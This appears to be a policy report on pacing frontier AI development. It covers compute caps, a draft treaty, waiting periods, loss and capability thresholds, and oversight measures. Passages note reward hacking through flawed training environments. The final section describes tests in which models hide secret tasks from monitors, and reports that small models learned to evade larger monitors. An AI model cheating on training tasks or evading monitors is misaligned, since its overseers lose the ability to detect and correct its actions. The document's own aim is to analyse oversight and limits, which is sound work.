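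A shorter response window calls for more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 31.8 months if the cost of monitoring is halved. These figures come from illustrative inputs and are not forecasts. They also assume that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use a temporary lead at once. In the same simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would still not be the first to reach AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, even if the leader waited out the full 36-month pause. Cheating would therefore gain the follower little if reaching that goal first were all that mattered.

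Agreements are hardest to keep between near-equals. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader, but is still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement between such parties could not start at the main example's monitoring cost, but could at half that cost. Faster growth in hardware also shortens the life of an agreement. If computing power doubled every three months instead of six, the main example would hold for 10.9 months instead of 18.9. A pause in capability research that lets both sides keep building data centres therefore becomes harder to sustain with every month they build.

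## Caps on computing power and on AI-led research

Compute is the easiest input to limit, because developers need so much of it and can estimate the amount before they start. The usual rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 2 trillion tokens (2 × 10¹²) therefore takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹², or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

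An inspector could calculate the same figure from the hardware. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a developer keeps 1,000 of them working at half that speed, this training run takes about 28 days. A company whose chips had been busy for much longer than its reported models required would need to explain the difference.

### Three kinds of cap

A fixed ceiling sets the most compute that anyone may use to train one model. It has to include the compute used to train any earlier model that the new one was built from, or developers could stop at the ceiling and continue training the same model under a new name. The ceiling limits the leader first, while followers can keep scaling up until they reach it too.

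A capped growth rate lets the largest permitted training run grow by a set factor each year, for example by doubling. This fits the goal of gradual change because no party can scale up suddenly, but the parties have to agree on the starting point as well as the rate.

A cap on total chips limits the computing capacity of a whole company or country. It covers pretraining, RL, inference and research experiments, so developers gain nothing by relabelling one as another. It also restricts ordinary customers, who may contribute nothing to the danger. It still leaves room for a sudden breach, because a company that used 5% of its chips for frontier training could increase its training compute twentyfold by turning away its customers.

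Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine a fixed ceiling with a limit on unsupervised chips. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition of states. Its main numerical limits are these:

| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
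|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Chips outside monitored sites | No concentration larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent |

The halt could last for decades, but it counts as an extremely slow pacing rule because it could be lifted under certain conditions. One possible condition is a record of several years' success in solving alignment problems.

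The ceiling is low enough that the 100-billion-parameter model above would exceed it by a fifth. Models that anyone could download in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would also exceed it. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones at that scale. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling cautiously because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous capabilities, and they think a ceiling set too high would do enormous damage.

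The chip limit fits these thresholds fairly well. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about two weeks at half speed to reach 10²² FLOP, but four years to reach 10²⁴. A small group with unmonitored chips could therefore exceed the lower threshold but would struggle to reach the upper one.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) calls for hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI systems. The training cap would limit how powerful a system could become, and the operating cap would limit how fast it could work. Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would write both caps into law and build them into AI chips, using security features like those in modern phones. Only a handful of companies make such chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps through the existing supply chain.

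### How better algorithms erode a cap

A fixed ceiling in FLOP allows more capable models as training methods improve. For their treaty, Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could build a model under the ceiling that would have taken 27 times as much compute at the start.

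Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a rule lets physical compute double each year while algorithmic efficiency triples, effective compute grows sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years.

A cap would still slow growth, because growth without one has been faster. An analysis by Epoch AI, which Scher and colleagues cite, found that the compute used to train frontier models grew four to five times a year. Multiplying 4.5 by the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms gives growth in effective compute of 13.5 times a year. The same gain would take about 28 months instead of 12 if physical compute were frozen, and about 17 months if it doubled each year. A total freeze on the size of training runs would therefore slow the growth of effective compute by somewhat more than half, provided that algorithms kept improving at the old rate.

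They may not, because the threefold figure is an average and some gains come in large jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. AI may also be raising the average. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR's team spent 11 weeks on company data about models, compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of it.

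The estimated speed-up is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It fell to 1.4 when the team included other companies' models. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. A joint cap would face the same difficulty, because setting it requires the data that the parties least want their rivals to see.

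METR measured how fast models improve, not how fast training becomes more efficient. If efficiency research sped up by similar factors, a speed-up of 1.1 would raise the threefold yearly gain in efficiency to 3.3-fold, and a speed-up of 2.9 would raise it to 24-fold. A treaty written for one end of that range would fail badly at the other. The table shows three cases, including a doubling of the old pace, which would produce two threefold gains each year.

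| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after three years, fixed ceiling | Effective compute after three years, physical compute doubling yearly | Where a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to be after three years to keep effective compute level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 64× | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 3× | 27× | 216× | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 9× | 729× | 5,832× | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

At the old rates and without a cap, effective compute would grow about 2,460-fold in three years. If efficiency improved ninefold a year, a rule that let physical compute double each year would leave effective compute growing faster than before the rule.

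A cap on a developer's total chips has an advantage over a ceiling on single training runs because it could also slow gains in algorithmic efficiency. Researchers need compute to test new algorithms, and a ceiling on single runs leaves them free to run thousands of experiments below it.

### Falling ceilings and limits on research

The parties could lower the ceiling as methods improve. With efficiency tripling every year, the draft treaty's upper threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years, which would ban work that had needed no permission. The number of chips allowed without monitoring would also have to fall, from 16 H100s to less than one within three years. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They think monitoring those computers would be wrong, and doubt that anyone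 could do it.

If the cap falls as algorithms improve, someone also has to measure algorithmic efficiency. Auditors could test published methods, but each developer gains by hiding its own improvements, because they let it build more capable systems under the cap. A nominally equal cap would therefore favor the party with the best secret algorithms.

For these reasons, the draft treaty would also prohibit research that contributes to more capable general AI or that could defeat the treaty's verification methods. Besides the steady gains and the occasional jump, Scher and colleagues worry about approaches other than deep learning, the technique behind all current frontier models. Another approach might need so little compute that no limit on chips would restrict it.

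They propose to check compliance through whistleblowers, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. Inspectors would also make sure that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. They think this is manageable partly because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

That last assumption is becoming weaker. In one test that Anthropic cites, a model is given the code and data behind a published paper and asked to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing research is easier than originating it, but if AI systems take over more of the work, a small team with a good model and enough chips could do what once took a large laboratory. Inspectors who track the experts would then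 learn less about how much research was going on.

Restricting AI research would seriously reduce scientific freedom, and Scher and colleagues accept that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. They point to existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research as precedents. But dangerous training methods are hard to identify, because the same improvement might help a university build a medical model cheaply and a frontier developer build a more capable general system. The draft treaty makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars, which protects people who build products more than those who study how learning works. The treaty would also require governments to monitor researchers, a power they could abuse. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built by a private company might leave perhaps one to ten people in control, which they consider a greater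 danger to freedom.

How persuasive this is depends on how dangerous one thinks continued progress would be. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone would see a narrow ban on research as a small sacrifice. Someone who wants an extra year or two for safety work could accept an imperfect cap on computing power without any restriction on research.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

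A cap on pretraining compute alone would miss much of what makes current models useful and dangerous. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that reinforcement learning (RL) is the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Kaplan makes this point about pretraining loss, which does not depend on RL, but it applies equally to pretraining compute. The draft treaty avoids this gap by limiting total training compute.

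Counting the compute used for reinforcement learning takes more care. The model first produces attempts at a task, which takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and then learns from them, which takes the usual 6. If the developer trains the model on only one attempt in four, each token used for training requires 4 × 2 + 6, or 14 operations per parameter. A rule that counted only the learning would then miss more than half the compute. Producing attempts is also the same kind of computation as answering customers, so a developer could try to report it as customer use.

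Inference raises a harder problem, because developers can get more from a finished model by letting it reason for longer or by running more copies, and a ceiling on training limits neither. At 2 operations per parameter for each token, the 100-billion-parameter model would use as much compute to write 6 trillion tokens as it took to train. Scher and colleagues saw early signs of the problem in OpenAI's o-series models, which improved their answers by using more compute when answering. They warned that their proposed treaty would become less effective if governments waited.

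Scher and colleagues' plan depends on stopping early. They write that governments would have to control inference as well as training if developers had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe merely by being run, or one that could substantially automate AI development. The second kind of model could find more efficient algorithms that offset restrictions on hardware. METR's finding suggests that frontier developers are already partway to building one. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need to limit the use of the strongest existing models. Scher and colleagues left this out because such limits would be more invasive.

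Aguirre's operating cap addresses this directly, but the parties would have to decide what counts as one system. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked together. If each copy of a model had its own allowance, a developer could get around the cap by running more copies. If all copies shared a single allowance, the cap would restrict a popular product as tightly as a dangerous swarm of agents.

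### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's November 2026 proposal restricts what the newest models may do but does not limit chips or human researchers. He treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. AI companies have been at the low end for years, using models to write code for filtering data or to make their chips' calculations more efficient. He thinks full RSI, at the high end, may soon be possible and that no company should do it, so the law needs a line somewhere between these existing uses and full RSI.

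Amodei would draw the line with a waiting period. A developer that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait a set time before using it to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first and would let a qualified agency lengthen the period substantially (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Because the line depends on the model's age, regulators would not have to sort research tasks into harmless and dangerous ones.

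Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days without asking its rivals to match it. Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) notes that safety and security work is exempt and that Amodei calls the company's steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company will wait longer if its work on safety and security has not come far enough by January.

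The effect of a wait depends on how good the previous model is, because research continues with that model in the meantime. If the old model lets a laboratory work at a fraction r of the speed it would reach with the new one, a wait of w days sets research back by about w × (1 − r) days. At r = 0.8, a 60-day wait sets it back by 12 days.

Häggström, a mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, generously assumes that all progress halts during each wait. A 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would then delay disaster by 84 days, which he finds hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI could accelerate its own development, and assumed that research continues with the older systems during each wait. A 14-day wait at each step delayed superintelligence by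 37 days in total. A 60-day wait, more than four times as long, delayed it by 126 days, only 3.4 times as much.

About four months is well short of the extra year or two Amodei had hoped for. These numbers come from one mathematical model of a process that nobody has observed, but the reasoning behind them is simple and probably sound, because the second-best AI model is usually almost as good as the best. The same formula also shows an advantage of the proposal. If a new model were far ahead of its predecessor, r would be low and the wait would slow progress much more, so the proposal would have the most effect when progress came in large jumps. Evaluators would also have time to examine such a model before it began work on the next one.

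The waiting period would not prevent full RSI. Once it ended, a developer could let the model build its successor without human direction, wait another 60 days, and do the same again. Preventing that would require either an agency willing to extend the wait for as long as necessary or a separate rule requiring people to direct the research.

As a legal limit, the wait has the advantage of specifying a clear number of days, and embedded evaluators could check a company's records of which models its researchers had used. The definitions would need more work, because a company could release a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last, or delay declaring a model finished while continuing to train it. The safety exemption is sensible but would invite abuse, since research on making a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable.

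Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. This gap illustrates why a joint rule might help. Amodei notes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of its lead. Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should accept that loss unconditionally.

### Anthropic's measures as possible limits

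*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, reports the company's current figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic designed these three measures to inform the public, and said it would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed on pacing. Embedded evaluators are to monitor the measures, but it is a separate question whether these could also serve as limits.

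For the first measure, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The concern is a shift from AI that collaborates with people to AI that makes consequential decisions, such as the direction of research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The figure is useful as a warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to fully automating it by year's end.

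The share of research led by AI would make a poor cap. If the law allowed AI to lead at most 30% of a company's research, somebody would have to judge who led each project. A company near the limit could have an employee formally approve decisions that the model had already made. It could also add minor projects led by people, which would lower the percentage without slowing anything. Even if the company complied honestly, the cap would not limit the pace of research, since the total could double while the share stayed the same.

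Oversight of agents works better as a condition than as a cap. A rule could require people or monitoring systems to review a minimum share of what agents do on a company's own systems, and bar the company from running more agents until they do. The pace of development would then depend on the pace of supervision, which is close to what advocates of pacing want. But a reviewer who approves everything would count toward the minimum as much as a careful one, so inspectors would have to test the reviews, for example by planting bad actions and recording how many the reviewers caught.

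Compute allocation is the best candidate for a binding limit. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible way to pace development. In the AI Futures Project's example, the shares of compute reserved for outside customers and openly published safety research leave at most 5% for everything else, including research on more capable models. Companies would be tempted to label some of that research as safety work, but the requirement to publish would expose much of the mislabeling.

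Capping the share of compute that a company spends on capability research does not cap the amount. If the company's total compute doubled and its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 5% left for capability research would provide six times as much effective compute after one year and 36 times as much after two. To keep that effective compute constant, the company would have to cut the share to about 0.8% after one year and 0.14% after two, at which point small errors in classifying the work would matter more than the limit itself. A cap on the company's total chips would slow that decline, but the share would still have to fall by two-thirds each year to offset the better algorithms.

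## Shared capability thresholds

A compute cap has to fall every year because better algorithms get more out of each operation. A capability threshold avoids this by limiting ability directly. No party may go past a measured level until its safeguards pass a stated test, whether it got there with more chips or better methods. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and often far less. A ceiling at 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed these models, including those that advanced the frontier.

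Some companies already set their own thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which a developer names in advance the capabilities that would be intolerably risky without sufficient safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training to build biological or nuclear weapons. But a developer that writes its own framework can loosen it when a rival pulls ahead. A shared threshold would remove that excuse because the rival would face the same limit.

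### When each party may go on

Developers that agree on a capability threshold still have to agree on when each of them may exceed it. For example, developers A, B and C may reach the threshold at different times, and their safeguards may also pass the test at different times.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the limit | March | June | December |
| Safeguards pass the test | August | July | February |
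| May go on if only the level is common | August | July | February |
| May go on if nobody may pass before 1 October | October | October | February |
| May go on if all wait for the slowest | February | February | February |

If developers share only the capability level that triggers a pause, each waits until its own safeguards are ready. B continues before A, even though A was three months ahead, so the rule rewards safety work. It also gives A a reason to rush its safety work when it sees that B is nearly ready.

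A common date removes that reason, at least until October. But the parties must choose the date before they know how hard the safety problems will be. If they choose badly, the date either adds nothing to the test or holds back developers that are ready.

If everyone waits for the slowest, nobody needs to fear that a rival will go first. But C can then hold up everyone else, and gains by doing so, because A's nine-month lead over C disappears while they wait. The rule would need a way to stop a follower from failing on purpose.

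### Loss and perplexity

The most discussed threshold of 2026 uses a score from pretraining. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token. Perplexity is e raised to the loss.

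If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.6, the negative logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69, 1.61 and 0.51. Their average, the loss, is 0.73, and the perplexity is 2.07, which is about the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. More than half of the loss comes from the third token, which had a probability of only 0.2. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

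### OpenAI's proposals

On 22 November, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers use this score to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki sees a modern AI model as essentially a predictor trained on a very large amount of data. A predictor is equivalent to a compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. In his view, most other techniques make use of the intelligence that this training produces.

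If so, surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, which a limit on loss would restrict. Pachocki adds that the score works no matter how much of the research AI systems do. This is an advantage over trying to work out how much of a company's research was done by people and how much by AI.

OpenAI's chief scientist backed the proposal with data that companies usually keep secret. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019. From GPT-3.5 onwards, it has measured perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training.

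| Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | Model or ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.904 | 2.47 | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.876 | 2.40 | GPT-4.5 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Models begin to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend for METR to figures OpenAI published for 13 models, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to Pachocki's window in five or six months, compared with about three years at the older rate. Developers that want to agree on a limit before anyone reaches the window may have very little time.

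The bend in the curve probably reflects a real acceleration, though part of it could come from how OpenAI took the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that it admits to having little held-out data. Newer models may also train on more code and so do better on a test made of code. But the acceleration came well after the change of tokens, and evidence from open-weight models suggests that the choice of text matters little.

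Pachocki's limit would apply until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought. Further limits would follow. He also wants developers to agree on how to test such models, and how to attack one another's safety arguments, by the time anyone first uses the models.

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's wording at length. The wording leaves open how the developers would synchronise. Pachocki writes of "our ability" to understand and monitor AI, which could mean that the whole field reaches the milestone together. In that case, one laboratory's breakthrough could free every laboratory from the limits. Kaplan describes a proposal in which each laboratory adopts the limits and waits for "their ability" to improve. On that reading, each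 laboratory would have to qualify separately.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman turned the idea into company policy on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and proof that safeguards are sufficient before anyone passes each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman also argue that careful laboratories need shared rules to avoid falling behind. They cite OpenAI's decision in September to pause training and testing of its most capable models, which they say hurt the company's competitive position.

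The essay gives no number for the first limit, no timetable and no penalty, and it names nobody to judge compliance. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, since rivals are more likely to accept a number they helped to choose. But the limit is set "relative to people", and a loss of 0.76 does not show how a model compares with a person. Also, if people count as more capable when they work with AI, each better model raises the limit for the next one.

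### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models dated August, September and November 2026. The November model shows a large drop in loss and scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, according to 机器之心.

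Kaplan sees three drawbacks in loss as a limit. The first is that it leaves out whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. His evidence combines OpenAI's losses with an internal index that Anthropic uses to score general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
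| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 15.5 points apart. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The gap is smaller among Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly equal losses and score 130, 133 and 140.

These examples prove that a large gain can fail to show up in loss. They are weaker evidence of how much loss would understate gains now, because they come from 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's loss was falling slowly. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the progress in that period had to come from other sources. Pretraining has contributed much more since then.

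Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how fast models would improve under a cap. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on a public capability index from its release date and its loss, adjusted for differences in how the models split text. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best such models overall. The result hardly changed when he measured loss on web text instead of code.

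So a cap might halve the pace of progress at best. Ivanov warns that progress at the closed frontier may differ, particularly once a cap leaves developers with only the later stages of training to improve. They would then move people and compute into those stages, which could speed up the remaining half of progress.

That shift is also the third drawback Kaplan lists, and he thinks the alternative path may be more dangerous. If an RL task has a flaw that lets the model score well by cheating, training teaches it to cheat. Anthropic has thousands of these training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Larsen, Lifland and Westover think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing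 proposal*, 2026). Such a model could then probably build smarter systems without breaking the cap.

The remaining drawback Kaplan lists is that developers could raise a model's loss without making the model less capable. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet the model could be extremely capable.

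Less drastic tricks would also work. Suppose a developer moves 10% of every real token's probability to a meaningless token. The loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, which cancels almost five years of OpenAI's progress at the older rate. The model loses no knowledge, and the developer can undo the change after the test. An auditor who read the code would notice this quickly. Cases are harder when the developer has a plausible reason for the change, such as a switch to training the model to predict several tokens at once.

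### Comparing one developer with another

Each company measures loss on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. Kaplan therefore treats only the slopes of the two curves as comparable, not their levels.

Reported losses would differ even on the same text if developers divided it into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a program equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. One developer splits the program into 1,300 tokens and reports an average loss of 0.92 per token. The other splits it into 1,600 and reports 0.75. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are.

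The parties can fix this by dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens, and by having a third party choose one secret set of texts for everyone. Larsen and colleagues expect this to be fairly easy. OpenAI staff also replied that adjusting for tokens was not hard.

Pachocki himself raises two difficulties that would remain: a model's loss does not show which dangerous things it can do, and nobody knows how low loss can go. Loss must have a floor because some of what people write is unpredictable. If the floor is 0.50, reducing loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the avoidable error. If the floor is 0.65, the same reduction removes 55%, and may bring a much larger change in ability. Evenly spaced limits on loss could therefore permit increasingly large jumps in ability.

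Larsen and colleagues worry more about the progress that developers would accumulate while a limit was in place. Researchers could keep finding better methods without using them in a large training run, and a company that broke the rule or stole the methods could then advance very quickly. If efficiency tripled each year, after two years such a company could do nine times as much with the same chips. As in Gan's model of a pause, the danger of a breakout would grow while the visible gap stayed the same. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because a rough standard could improve over time. They would like it much better if it came with restrictions on new pretraining methods.

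### What else a threshold could measure

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also suggests combining these measures with Amodei's waiting period for new models. An agreed score could help decide which models are "significantly" more capable than their predecessors and so have to wait. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others and to keep working with outside evaluators. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, and accepts that there is no mature science of alignment yet.

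Overall capability is the closest substitute for loss. An index such as the one from Epoch AI combines many tests, using a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model gets an ability C and each test a difficulty D. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

1/(1 + e^−(C − D))

A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals a test's difficulty, 73% of the time when its ability is one unit higher, and 95% of the time when it is three units higher. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that because models and tests share a scale, evaluators can estimate a model's score even if it has taken only some of the tests.

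Epoch AI ranks the four OpenAI models in the same order as Kaplan does, scoring GPT-4o between 128 and 130 depending on the version, GPT-4.5 at 137, o1 at 142 and o3 at 147. This supports his point that loss can put models in the wrong order, though the two indices are not fully independent because Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's method and uses much of its data. Most of the tests Anthropic added are private, so a score of 150 on one index is not equivalent to 150 on the other. The parties would have to choose a single index and agree on every test in it.

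They would also have to keep replacing the tests. In the formula above, a model five units above a test's difficulty scores 99.3%, and one six units above it scores 99.8%. Errors in the questions easily hide a difference that small. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes how this happened to MMLU, once a standard test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Since about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%.

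New tests can separate strong models again, but they can also change how fast progress appears to be. Epoch AI examined four measures for signs of acceleration and found none in an index built from a programming test called WeirdML. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. A developer whose models were weak at one kind of task would have a reason to argue for including that task, since a lower score would keep the developer under the limit for longer.

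Task length is easier for the public to understand. METR records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Until safeguards are ready, a rule might forbid agents that can complete, say, a month of expert work. Task length compares AI with people directly, as Altman and Brockman want, and unlike a percentage score, it has no maximum.

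But someone has to find and time people doing month-long tasks, and the tasks also have to resemble real work. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests. A model's score also depends on how much evaluators spend on running it. A 50% success rate may be far too low for some jobs but more than enough for a cyberattack that an agent can try repeatedly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter most for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

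A threshold based on automated research would target the ability that motivates many of the recent proposals. Kaplan's stated aim is to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and neither loss nor a general index measures self-improvement. But METR's range for Anthropic was so wide that the company might already have passed a limit set at a twofold speed-up, or might still be well short of it. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

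No single measure is good enough, but a rule could use several and apply as soon as a developer reached any one limit. If the rule set limits on both loss and a general index, GPT-4.5 might reach the first and o3 the second. A developer would have to fake two different kinds of result to avoid the rule. This would also cause more false alarms, since an error in either measure could stop a harmless model.

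### Learning the level too late

A developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but learns most of the model's abilities only after building it. By then, thieves can steal the model and employees can use it. A threshold based on the abilities of finished models therefore cannot stop a developer from reaching it by accident. It can require the developer to keep the model locked away or delete it, but that promise would be much harder to keep after the developer has spent a fortune on training.

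Loss is better than the alternatives here because developers can forecast it from smaller runs and check it during training, which lets them stop close to a chosen value. They cannot do this with the abilities that come with that value. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, who says nobody predicted which abilities would appear where on OpenAI's curve. Pachocki also says he does not know what to expect in the next window.

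Forecasts can narrow the gap. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six ways of predicting AI agents' test scores. Some methods predicted scores directly from compute or release date, while others first estimated a general measure of ability. The researchers checked the methods against existing models' results.

A cautious rule would leave a margin for forecasting errors. If a forecast of a model's index score typically misses by 3 points, a developer that wants a 95% chance of staying below 160 has to aim for about 155. Ivanov cites an estimate that the frontier advances 16.6 points a year, so a 5-point margin equals about three and a half months of progress. The margin would still be too small if a new method brought an unusually large jump, and the sharp improvement in Anthropic's November model suggests that such jumps happen.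 Testing partway through training would help, but reinforcement learning can add abilities quickly near the end.

### What a monitorability test would require

OpenAI's first threshold depends on whether people can still monitor AI, so applying it requires a test that a developer can fail. A monitor is a person or another AI system that reads a model's reasoning or watches its actions and reports misbehavior. Evaluators can give a model an ordinary task and a secret one, tell it to hide the secret one, and count how often the monitor notices the secret task.

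METR has run experiments of this kind, and its *Notes* report mixed results. In August 2025 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all struggled to evade monitors. Two months later, researchers found that small models could learn to evade larger monitors, although harder secret tasks were easier to detect. This suggests testing models after they have practised evasion, because ordinary training might give them that practice by accident.

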